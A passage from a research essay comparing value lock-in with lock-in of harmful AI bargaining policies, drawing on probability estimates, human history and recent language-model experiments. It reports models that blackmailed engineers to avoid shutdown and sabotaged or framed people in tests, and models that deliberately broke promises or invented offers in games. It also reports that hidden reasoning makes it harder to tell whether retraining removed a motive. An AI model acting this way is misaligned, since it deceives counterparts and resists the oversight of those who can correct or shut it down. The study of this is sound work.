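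The initial division of space would matter greatly in such a world. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the most powerful groups at the time would get nearly everything, while an auction would favour the richest. A rule based on moral principles could also go badly if the principles were mistaken. The decision might come soon after AI transformed the economy, since MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

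Whether defence-dominance would also prevent disastrous wars depends on whether attackers can destroy what they can't conquer. A distant attacker has old information and long supply lines, while the defender has its factories close by. But planets follow predictable orbits and space offers few places to hide, so a power might be able to wreck a star system it couldn't conquer, and could therefore still make threats. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if nobody prevents threats, the future could lose much of its value or even become worse than nothing. Defences that could stop both conquest and destruction would make value lock-in easier and, once the territory was divided, make bargaining failure much less dangerous.

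Several powers could also lock in values by treaty. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could design AI systems to pursue a compromise between them, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This would solve Alice and Bob's problem, because Alice could no longer break her promise when she grew stronger. The enforcing AI would be a dominant institution over everything the treaty covered. But the parties would first have to agree on the compromise, so this route to value lock-in depends on successful bargaining, and a failed negotiation could end in a catastrophic war.

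A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks what would happen if several undying institutions with conflicting values kept fighting. Natural selection might then determine which survived, leaving the future as open as the course of evolution. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses a similar possibility, in which competition between digital minds or a rush to settle space wears away people's values and produces a world almost nobody would have chosen. Strong defences would limit this process, because an inefficient institution could survive if it were impossible to conquer. Without such defences, competition could eliminate bargaining policies too, since a power that kept starting ruinous wars would probably not last.

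Fixed values can also include fixed demands. If two institutions' founding charters both forbid giving up the same planet, the dispute will last as long as the charters do. The institutions might still avoid war by leaving the matter unsettled, but neither could accept a deal that gave the planet away.

### How long a feature has to last

A small yearly chance of change adds up quickly. If a value or policy has a 5% chance of being revised each year, its probability of surviving 10 years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and its probability of surviving 1,000 years is about 5 in 10²³. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it needs a yearly chance of revision of about 7 in 10 million.

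| Yearly chance of revision | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 5 in 10²³ | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 4 in 100,000 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 7 in 10 million | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

Replacing 5% with 1% or even 0.1% makes no practical difference to the last column. Even stability that is impressive by human standards can't preserve values for a million years. That requires a yearly chance of change close to zero, which the saved copies, resets and supervision described earlier are meant to achieve.

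A harmful bargaining policy can do its damage much sooner. With the same 5% yearly chance of revision, it has a 60% chance of still being in place for a decisive dispute ten years from now. Unless the dispute ends in extinction, though, the damage may not be permanent.

The date of the decisive dispute is unknown, so what matters is how likely it is each year compared with how likely the policy is to be revised. If each year has a 2% chance of a decisive dispute and, when none occurs, a 5% chance that somebody revises the policy, the dispute comes first about 29% of the time. If developers replace their systems so often that the yearly chance of revision is 50%, the figure falls to about 4%. MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years at more than one in three. Such an explosion could bring decisive disputes closer,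 but it could also make developers and AIs revise their policies faster. If both rates rose in the same proportion, the chance that the dispute came first would hardly change.

The table may also make value lock-in look less likely than it is, because it treats the yearly chance of revision as known. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true rate is 5% a year and a 10% chance that an institution has cut it to one in 10 million. If the low rate is the true one, the institution has about a 90% chance of lasting a million years, so the overall probability is about 9%. Using the average rate of about 4.5% a year would instead put that probability near zero. Over very long periods, nearly all the probability of survival comes from the chance that somebody has found a way to stop change almost completely.

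### What else has to go wrong in a negotiation

A bargaining policy causes a catastrophe only if it lasts until the dispute, the other side has an incompatible policy, and the two sides fail to renegotiate in time. For illustration, suppose the policy has a 60% chance of lasting until the dispute, a 30% chance of being incompatible with the other side's if it does, and a 20% chance of not being renegotiated after that. The chance of all three is then 3.6%.

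This figure assumes at least two powers able to harm each other. If the chance of that is one half, the figure falls to 1.8%. If only half of such failures would do permanent damage, it falls further to 0.9%.

The last factor, the chance of failing to renegotiate, is especially uncertain. If safe Pareto improvements cut it to 0.05, the original 3.6% would become 0.9%. But the factors aren't independent. A policy that has survived ten years of attempts to change it may be unusually rigid, and that rigidity can also prevent a last-minute deal. If the chance of failing to renegotiate with the policy's holder were 0.5, the result would be 9%, ten times the 0.9% estimate.

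A world with several powers also has several negotiations that could go wrong. Five powers make ten pairs, and if each pair independently had a 3.6% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 31%. The pairs probably wouldn't be independent, though. Several might use the same safeguards, or all the danger might come from one stubborn power. If either all the pairs failed or none did, the chance would still be 3.6%. A near-disaster between two powers might also persuade the others to change their policies.

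### Turning ten years of power into a million

The point of no return for value lock-in might come well before anyone has the technology to preserve values permanently. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years and uses that time to become very likely to hold power for another 20. During those 20 years, it finds a way to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity," by analogy with a rocket that is fast enough never to fall back.

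If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover more than a million years. With a 5% chance of losing power in each period, the government survives all 17 with probability 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. The same 5% chance every year would make survival practically impossible. A 20% chance of losing power in each period would cut the 42% to about 2%. But if the chance started at 5% and halved with every period, the government would have about a 90% chance of never losing power.

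The government could also decide gradually what to preserve, at first securing only its own position and later particular laws or moral norms. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues say that people who are reluctant to fix any values yet could first make society stable in other ways, then become steadily more confident in their values over hundreds of years, so that no single moment would count as the lock-in. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have achieved something like this. Their liberal ideas have lasted in modified form for more than 250 years, and could last far longer if the United States won the race to superintelligence and then built AI-run institutions around them.

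Escape velocity weakens the contrast between the two kinds of lock-in, because both could start with a decade in which somebody holds the wrong policy or too much power. After that decade, however, the government has to keep succeeding in each later period, whereas the result of a war that has killed everyone is permanent without further effort. A bargaining policy passed from one generation of AIs to the next could in principle reach escape velocity too, unless the AIs dropped it because it harmed them.

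Value lock-in also requires several things to go wrong. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that some power gains a position no rival can overturn, a 0.3 chance that it then wants to fix its values forever, and a 0.42 chance that it succeeds for a million years. The product is about 6%, which is higher than the 0.9% for a permanent bargaining catastrophe between two powers, but the order could easily reverse. If only one ruler in fifty wanted to fix its values forever, the 6% would fall to 0.4%, and a world with many stubborn powers could raise the bargaining figure. These calculations can't show which kind of lock-in is more likely. But values can last for a million years only if the yearly chance of change becomes tiny or keeps falling, while a bargaining policy has to last only until a decisive dispute occurs.

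## What human societies show about lasting bargaining norms, values and institutions

History can show how long norms, values and institutions have lasted without advanced AI, and whether people give up the ones that harm them. It can't test the strongest claims about lock-in, because nothing people have built or believed has lasted a million years.

### How a bargaining norm takes hold

In the 1990s, the economist H. Peyton Young developed a model of how a norm for dividing things can arise without anyone designing it. Pairs of people repeatedly bargain over something, such as a harvest, and each demands a share. If the demands total no more than 100%, both people get what they demanded, and otherwise they get nothing. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, assumes that people know only a sample of others' recent demands. They expect the next opponent to behave like those in the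 sample and usually make the demand that would then earn them the most. Occasionally they make a different demand, by mistake or as an experiment.

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated a version in which each player demands 30%, 50% or 70%. A demand for 30% always succeeds. A demand for 50% succeeds unless the opponent demands 70%, and a demand for 70% succeeds only if the opponent demands 30%.

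Suppose landlords and tenants play this game, and each remembers the last ten demands from the other side. If everyone has always asked for half, each does best to keep doing so. An unequal norm also sustains itself. If landlords have always asked for 70 and tenants for 30, a tenant who asks for 50 expects to get nothing, and a landlord who asks for 50 expects to get 50 instead of 70.

Enough random demands can overturn either norm, but equality is harder to overturn. Under the unequal norm, a landlord who remembers three tenants asking for 50 and seven asking for 30 expects 0.7 × 70, or 49, if she demands 70. She is sure of 50 if she demands half, so she switches. Under the equal norm, a tenant who remembers three of ten landlords asking for 70 still expects 0.7 × 50, or 35, from asking for half, which is better than the 30 he would get by backing down. He has no reason to back down until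 at least four of the ten have asked for 70. If random demands are rare, a society will therefore spend most of its time at or near equal division over a long enough period. Young calls this the stochastically stable outcome.

This can take a very long time. If people make a random demand 10% of the time, with each of the three options equally likely, a tenant asks for half by accident once in 30 deals. A landlord who remembers her last ten tenants changes her mind only if at least three of them did so, and the chance of that is about one in 270. If she remembers twenty tenants, she needs to see at least six such demands, and the chance of changing even this one landlord's mind falls to about one in 28,000.

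In some simulations by Axtell and colleagues, 50 agents had a dark label and 50 had a light one. The labels meant nothing, but agents could remember them and treat the two groups differently. In one run, after 225 rounds, dark agents were demanding 70 from light agents, who settled for 30, while each group shared equally among its own members. Axtell and colleagues didn't measure how long such class systems last, because even with only 20 agents they broke down too rarely to study.

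They also found that agents without labels sometimes fall into a state where everyone asks for either 30 or 70. Two agents who ask for 70 get nothing, and two who ask for 30 leave 40% of the total unclaimed. The average agent gets about a quarter of the total, half of what an equal split would give. Yet in one simulation this state lasted for more than a billion rounds. Asking for half is never the best choice, because any opponent who would accept it would also accept a demand for 70. A norm that keeps causing conflict can therefore survive without benefiting anyone, as long as no agent can do better by changing alone.

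How long a norm lasts also depends on how agents learn. Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, replaced the memory of other agents' demands with a running average of what each of an agent's own demands had earned it. These agents can all get stuck asking for 30, because an agent that never asks for more never learns that it could get more. If they follow their past earnings only loosely, equal division is the only norm that survives, and if they follow them even more loosely, no norm forms. Weisbuch concludes that the model explains how existing biases grow and persist better than it explains how classes emerge from nothing. If so, an AI's initial habits could matter more than later chance events.

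People also settle on different norms under the same rules. In an experiment by Edoardo Gallo that Young describes, groups of six buyers spent 50 rounds bargaining with a computerised seller over 17 tokens. Each buyer saw a sample of the seller's earlier demands. In 11 of 13 groups, at least five buyers settled on the same demand for several rounds in a row, but this demand ranged from 9 tokens in some groups to 14 in others. However, chance may not determine which norm prevails in the long run. Another experiment, reported in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, suggests that an egalitarian division is the most likely long-run norm, even among people who don't know what their opponents could earn. The experiment was too short to test this directly.

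### Crop shares in Illinois

When people bargain mostly with their neighbours, different norms can hold in different places. In *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, Poza et al. (2011) repeated the simulation by Axtell and colleagues. When they placed the agents on a grid, different parts of the grid sometimes settled on different norms. Young and Burke (2000) found a similar pattern among Illinois farmers in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*.

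The data come from a 1995 survey of tenant farmers, which included 935 contracts that split the harvest between landlord and tenant. Under most standard economic models, a tenant's share should stay constant or fall as the soil improves, since a smaller share of a bigger harvest provides the same living. In the north of the state, 95% of the contracts gave the tenant half. In the south, 54% gave the tenant two thirds, 31% gave three fifths, and only 14% gave half.

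Southern soil is poorer on average, so the regional difference makes some economic sense. But the best farms in a county were often nearly twice as productive as the worst, and the shares hardly reflected this. Farms with equally good soil also used different shares in different regions.

Young and Burke explain the pattern with a model in which landlords care about both their income and using the same contract as their neighbours. In their imaginary state, a farm with good soil produces 85 per acre, and a tenant must earn at least 32 to stay. The landlord could offer a 40% share, which would give the tenant 34. But if all eight neighbours offer 50%, matching them costs the landlord only 8.5. If matching one neighbour is worth γ to the landlord, the landlord follows custom when 8γ is greater than 8.5, which means γ is more than about 1.06.

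Two regional customs can survive side by side in the same state even when the desire to conform is stronger. Northern landlords would lose income by adopting the more generous southern share, and only farms near the boundary have neighbours who use a different contract.

Custom also affects how much people earn. *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms* (Burke, 2015) studied more than 6,000 Illinois farms between 1980 and 1994. Tenants on farms with a soil rating 10 points higher earned about $5.60 more per acre each year, or 15% of the median tenant's income. Yields didn't rise enough to suggest that these tenants worked harder or were more skilled. Landlords may accept the loss because the customary crop share spares them an awkward negotiation with someone they must work with afterwards.

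The Illinois studies show that shares are surprisingly uniform, but not how long the customs have lasted. Other norms have lasted for decades. Alfred Winslow Jones, who founded the first hedge fund in the 1940s, charged 20% of profits and claimed that Phoenician merchants had done the same. According to Young, 20% remained the industry standard until shortly before 2015. In the early 1960s, the United States made it about as worthwhile to retire at 62 as at 65, but retirements still peaked at 65 well into the 1990s. Such norms are far from permanent, but a harmful bargaining norm that lasted a few decades could easily still be in place at the decisive dispute in the previous section's example, which is ten years away.

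### What counts as a fair offer

The ultimatum game, in which one player makes another a take-it-or-leave-it offer, measures more directly when people will refuse a deal. In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) had twelve field researchers run this and similar games in fifteen small-scale societies. Three were foragers, six grew crops by slash-and-burn, four were nomadic herders and two were small-scale farmers. Players bargained over substantial sums without knowing who their partners were.

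University students most often offer half, and they reject offers of 20% about half the time. Raising the stakes to as much as three months' income makes little difference. Average offers varied much more among the fifteen societies than among student groups, which is why Torges cites the study. People did not act purely out of self-interest in any of the societies.

Players tended to be more generous and cooperative in societies that traded more in markets and gained more from working together. Age, sex and wealth didn't consistently predict how individuals played. If people learn their standards of fairness from the way their society lives, those standards may change when that way of life does, though games played at a single time can't show how quickly.

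Different standards can still cause deals to fail. In a 1991 study that Young and Burke discuss, Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in Israel, Japan, the United States and Yugoslavia. Whether players accepted an offer depended less on its size than on how far it was from the most common offer in their country. A proposer who follows one country's custom could therefore insult a responder in another.

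### Norms that people knew were harmful

Duelling is a better test of whether people abandon a norm that makes them fight. From the Renaissance to the nineteenth century, a European gentleman who refused a challenge risked losing his honour, and many risked their lives instead. France tried to enforce a ban nine times in the nineteenth century and failed each time. Young points out that the politicians and journalists best placed to end the practice also had the most to lose by refusing to fight.

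The French made duelling less deadly by going back from pistols to rapiers and adopting rules that limited serious injuries, while the English and Americans kept using pistols. This resembles a safe Pareto improvement, since a man could still defend his honour with less risk of death. It may not have been a true one, because safer duels could have encouraged men to issue more challenges.

Chinese families ended foot binding by agreeing to stop together. For centuries, parents had bound their daughters' feet because they feared that the girls wouldn't otherwise find good husbands. Imperial bans achieved nothing, and a family that stopped alone would have harmed its daughter's prospects. Reformers then organised societies whose members promised both to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to stop their sons from marrying women with bound feet. Members' daughters could therefore marry other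 members' sons, and the practice almost disappeared within a generation.

These cases support both sides of the argument over whether AIs would repair harmful policies. People kept following norms they had good reason to abandon, but those norms could collapse quickly once enough people changed together. AIs that can verify each other's promises might arrange such a change much faster than Chinese reformers did.

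### How long constitutions last

Written constitutions are a clear attempt to fix institutions in advance. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) estimates that national constitutions adopted since 1789 have a life expectancy of about 19 years. If the risk were constant, about 5% of surviving constitutions would be replaced each year, and hardly any would last a century.

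The United States Constitution is more than two centuries old, while many others have lasted only a few years. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend, go into more detail and include more groups in the bargain. But a constitution that survives through amendment preserves less of what its founders wrote, which is a problem for anyone who wants to fix institutions permanently.

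The figure of 19 years can also understate or overstate how long institutions last. France has replaced its constitution while remaining a republic, and a country's parties, courts and army may keep working in much the same way under several constitutions. A dictator, on the other hand, may leave a constitution in force but ignore it. According to the review by Goldstein and colleagues, political scientists look beyond the text to the order in which decisions are made, since an early choice can become too hard to reverse.

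### Six centuries of hostility

Attitudes may last much longer than constitutions. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns that had attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death of 1348–50 with towns that had not. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were about six times as likely in the towns with a history of such attacks. These towns also gave the Nazi Party more votes and, after 1933, deported more of their Jews. By then Germany had gone through the Reformation, several devastating wars, industrialisation and many changes of government.

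Hatred of a particular group is one of the kinds of spite that Macé and colleagues worry about in AI. The German evidence suggests that it can survive for centuries without anybody storing or enforcing it, perhaps because parents pass it on to their children. But Voigtländer and Voth found less persistence in towns with a lot of trade or immigration. Traders had more to lose by being hostile to outsiders, and newcomers brought other attitudes. So even a preference for conflict may fade when people lose by acting on it or when the population changes.

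The economist Morgan Kelly described a statistical problem with this kind of research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so 300 towns may provide much less evidence than 300 independent cases would. If they provide only as much as 30 independent cases, the true margin of error is about three times as large as the usual formula implies, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of independent cases. A result that seemed to be four standard errors from zero, and so almost impossible to get by chance, would then be only about 1.3 standard errors away.

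Kelly tested more than two dozen published studies by replacing the historical variable with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. In most of them, the noise often predicted the modern outcome better than the real history did. Many impressive correlations between past and present could therefore arise merely because both follow some regional pattern.

Persistence researchers can reasonably reply that Kelly's test shows that a correlation might be an accident of geography, not that it is one. They can also reduce the problem by comparing places that are close together, as Voigtländer and Voth did in part of their analysis. If one town attacked its Jewish residents in 1349 and a nearby town didn't, a broad regional pattern is less likely to explain why they still differed in the 1920s. This makes the German study more convincing than one that compares distant regions, though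 neighbouring towns can still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

Selection bias is another difficulty, because historians and economists have more reason to write about an attitude that lasted 600 years than about the many that vanished within 60. Even if every published result were correct, together they would show that attitudes can persist for centuries, but not how often they do.

### From people to machines

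Human history gives little reason to think that values generally last longer than bargaining norms. Some hostile attitudes may have survived for centuries, but so did foot binding and duelling, and equal crop shares were already common in Italy and France when John Stuart Mill described them in 1848. There is more historical support for the shorter timescale that a bargaining catastrophe requires, since harmful norms have often lasted for decades. Values staying fixed for a million years has no precedent, so the case for it has to rest on new technology.

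Bargaining norms also persist among people because people expect each other to follow them, which may not be true of machines. A landlord asks for half because tenants and other landlords expect it, and would ask for something else if those expectations changed. An AI that has irrevocably committed itself to demanding 60% will keep demanding it even if every other agent has adopted a different norm. But a developer who still controls an AI might be able to replace its bargaining policy overnight, which nobody could do with the expectations of every farmer in Illinois.

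AIs that learn from each other might form conventions much as people do, but faster. In simulations by Axtell and colleagues, ten agents that each remembered 18 past demands took about a million rounds to leave the state where everyone asks for 30 or 70. AIs that made 100 deals a second could finish a million rounds in less than three hours, while people could never bargain that many times.

Better memory could cancel out this advantage. When agents remembered 13 demands, escape took somewhat over 100,000 rounds, nearly ten times as long as with eight. If that trend continued, agents that remembered 63 demands would need roughly a thousand trillion rounds, or about 300,000 years at 100 deals a second. Agents that made fewer random errors would take even longer. But capable AIs could probably discuss the problem and agree to change together, which the simulated agents can't do.

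Constitutions and regimes are an even weaker guide to what AI could preserve, because the techniques described earlier are meant to prevent the deaths, coups and disputed successions that end so many of them. A life expectancy of 19 years is still useful evidence about the period before those techniques work reliably, because a group that wants to rule forever must first hold power through ordinary human institutions.

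## What current AI models show about values and bargaining

Researchers can train two copies of an AI model differently and compare the results, which they can't do with a country's history. The best-studied systems are language models, which developers first train to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then to imitate examples of good responses (fine-tuning). Developers often then reward the models for responses that people or automated graders prefer (reinforcement learning). Experiments can show whether a disposition acquired at one stage survives the next, whether it reappears in later models, and whether ways of bargaining last as well as values do. These experiments can't show lock-in itself, because developers can still retrain or replace a model they dislike.

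### Values that carry over to new situations

The AI company Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared ways of training a model not to do this. In tests that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it did so 22% of the time.

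They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%, and almost tripling the amount of text reduced it to about 1%. A very different dataset worked just as well. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the AI gave them thoughtful advice but faced no temptation itself. This dataset contained only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 85 million for the examples that resembled the tests.

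The model trained on advice did best in a separate, wider audit, while training on examples like the tests did little to improve behaviour there. Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why an action is right teaches more than demonstrating it.

Such successes may be unusual. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since the most obvious method they tried had the same weakness.

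The same difference could matter for bargaining, though Kutasov and colleagues didn't test it. A model trained only on examples of an AI rejecting 40% of a sum of money might not apply the same standard when dividing computing power, while one that has learned why equal shares matter might apply it everywhere, including in negotiations its developers never considered. If so, the training methods that are best at instilling good values could also be best at instilling a rigid idea of fairness.

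### Whether later training undoes them

To test whether the new values would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model and put them all through reinforcement learning. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three had first learned from documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. These three behaved better than the other version from the start of reinforcement learning to the end.

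However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. A harder test would reward the model for abandoning its new values. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that early training can affect what a model learns later. They trained models on documents about a developer's specification of how its AI should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different specifications.

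Macé and colleagues left open whether spite acquired early in training would last. Li and colleagues' result suggests that the order of training can matter, at least for values that developers teach on purpose. It doesn't show that a spiteful motive picked up by accident would survive, or that later training couldn't remove it.

Developers can change many dispositions. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude, working by itself, retrained models that had ten kinds of problem, such as violating people's privacy. It improved their scores on public tests for all ten without making them less capable. These improvements might be narrow, like those from the first method in the blackmail experiments, but they show how easy it has become to attempt a repair.

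It may be getting harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If retraining stops a model from expressing a motive, developers may need to examine its internal workings to tell whether the motive is gone. This applies equally to a hidden political loyalty and a hidden willingness to fight.

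### From one model to the next

An existing model can pass values to a new one by writing its training data. Claude wrote much of the data in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues. It drafted the users' dilemmas, then compared the proposed answers with the constitution and rewrote them. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so the older model's judgment had a large effect on the new one.

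But the experiments didn't follow values through a chain of models, each teaching the next. Anthropic's staff also chose the constitution that Claude applied, and they could have replaced it before training another model. A value would persist without their support only if it survived a change to the constitution.

Values could also pass from one model to another through the models' users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which an AI learns its users' beliefs and repeats them, and the users then treat its answers as independent evidence (*The Lock-in Hypothesis*). They define lock-in as a set of ideas becoming dominant and persistent, though not necessarily for millions of years.

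In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users all try to estimate the same quantity. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting an opinion as much as one's own. The users don't realise that the AI's opinion already contains theirs, so they count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. This feedback loop reinforces itself if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1.

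With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and the group eventually finds the truth. Raising both weights to 0.2 makes the product 4, and the group is then certain never to settle on the truth. In simulations with the product at 1.1, all 15 runs converged on a false answer. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so even a chatbot with millions of users may stay below the threshold. People can also check facts elsewhere.

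The second test used a language model to play 100 people, who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about topics such as population decline. The authority knew only what the group already believed. On all four topics, the group clustered around an extreme view. The instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority, so the result shows what this feedback loop could do if real people behaved the same way.

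In the third test, Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages from about 838,000 real conversations with versions of ChatGPT. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, although other measures gave mixed results for one of those dates. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the losses were statistically significant.

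Qiu and colleagues regard this as early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. The study also measures what users wrote, which may not match the values of the AI or even of the users.

If the loop is real, it could make value lock-in more likely, because everyone's values would converge on a smaller set. But it could also make locked-in bargaining policies less likely to cause conflict if AIs everywhere learn the same standard for dividing things, because their demands would then be compatible. A mistaken standard could still leave some people with very little.

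### How current models bargain

Current models usually reach agreement in ordinary negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that they made a deal 98.9% of the time in a simulated supply chain where the parties had private information, compared with 100% for ideal bargainers. Their main problem was delay. They took about three rounds on average, while ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. After accounting for the value lost to delay, the study found that the models obtained 66% of the possible value, compared with 96% for ideal bargainers.

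*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that language models tend to make concessions the other side will accept, while people insist more on fairness. An AI that would rather fight than compromise wouldn't behave this way. A model that gives in too readily is easy to exploit, but two such models are unlikely to go to war with each other.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini tended to favour buyers and GPT-4.1-nano to favour sellers, almost regardless of the circumstances. Another model sometimes invented alternative offers to strengthen its position. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models could accurately work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this knowledge to get a better deal. Opening offers strongly influenced the final terms, and making the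 models state what they wanted in return for each concession didn't make the deals more efficient.

These weaknesses somewhat support DiGiovanni's doubt that general progress in AI will bring careful reasoning about bargaining. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* concludes that more capable models get more of the available value and are less likely to accept deals that leave them worse off. Still, getting a better price is much easier than deciding whether to make an irrevocable commitment, so improvement at the first may be only weak evidence of improvement at the second.

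*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from games in which three leading models wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the games with the most deception, the models had already planned privately to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke.

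When different models played together, some treated announcements as promises and others as empty talk. The models that treated them as promises earned less from the first round through the tenth. This resembles Torges's worry about AIs that different developers train separately. But ten rounds is a short time to learn from experience, and nobody tried to retrain the models that earned less.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests the same weakness by assigning announcements to the models, so that every model gets the same chances to gain from breaking one. It reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. But the announcements in these games are not binding. To learn how AIs would use credible commitments, researchers need games in which agents can bind themselves. Games between agents that can read each other's programs come closer to this, and *Policy-Conditioned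 Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that earlier experiments of this kind found both cooperation and deception.

### How cooperation changes between versions

The best evidence about successive models comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

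The cooperation rate of OpenAI's models in this game fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. That comparison exaggerates the change between generations, because Nano models are smaller than Mini models. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then 6.3%. But GPT-5.4, a larger and later model, cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline may not apply to OpenAI's larger models.

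Google's models moved the other way, with cooperation rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four larger models each cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Overall, a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

Models that cooperate at similar rates can have different motives. In games with a known end after ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, when the other player could no longer punish it. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

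A developer's training methods may therefore outlast any one model's dispositions. If a company keeps using the same methods, its next model may bargain like the last one even though no disposition has passed directly between them. But a change in methods, which OpenAI and Google may have made, could end years of apparent continuity with one release.

Values partly follow a similar pattern. In a 2025 study, Anthropic generated more than 300,000 scenarios and found that at least two models behaved in meaningfully different ways in over 220,000 of them. Models from the same developer shared some values but not others.

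Cooperation is only part of how an agent bargains. When Affonso had models demand shares of a sum, their average demands were between 32% and 51%, and the most cooperative models didn't demand less than the others. At these averages, few pairs of models would together demand more than the whole sum. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma isn't evidence of spite either, because a purely selfish player would defect too. A test for spite would let a model harm its opponent without gaining anything.

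Developers can also change strategic behaviour without meaning to. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of openly available models after pretraining, after fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. Averaged over six games, showing them the longer history reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point after pretraining, 8 after fine-tuning and 11 after the further training.

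Behavior could differ greatly between training stages. In one game, players could pay to benefit two others. With 40 rounds visible, the pretrained models paid about 54% of the time and the final models about 10%. But the pretrained models paid about as often when helping did very little good as when it did a lot, so many of their choices may have been close to random. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training removed an early tendency to help.

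### When a different prompt changes the policy

Researchers can sometimes change how a model plays a game without retraining it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested GPT-4o on four versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. For one of the measured choices, rewording the instructions cut the model's cooperation rate from at least 86% to at most 8% in every version. Its other choices changed much less.

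A model may also react to the name of a game instead of its payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) disguised the prisoner's dilemma by rewording it and replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with the names of shapes. It found that one model's tendency to defect depended on whether it recognised the game. Such a model could behave very differently in a real negotiation than in a textbook game.

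*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada et al., 2026) reports that changing models' instructions and fine-tuning the models on examples that reflect human preferences both improved their bargaining. So far, models' bargaining looks easy to change. But a company might lock in a harmful policy by refusing to change the instructions, even if the model would behave well under different ones.

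Attitudes to decision theory also vary between models. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases, including some where an agent meets another that reasons the same way. More capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. The Kimi experiment described earlier shows that training can also push a model towards causal decision theory. Neither result shows which theory a model would follow in a decision with real stakes for it.

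### Tests that would compare the two

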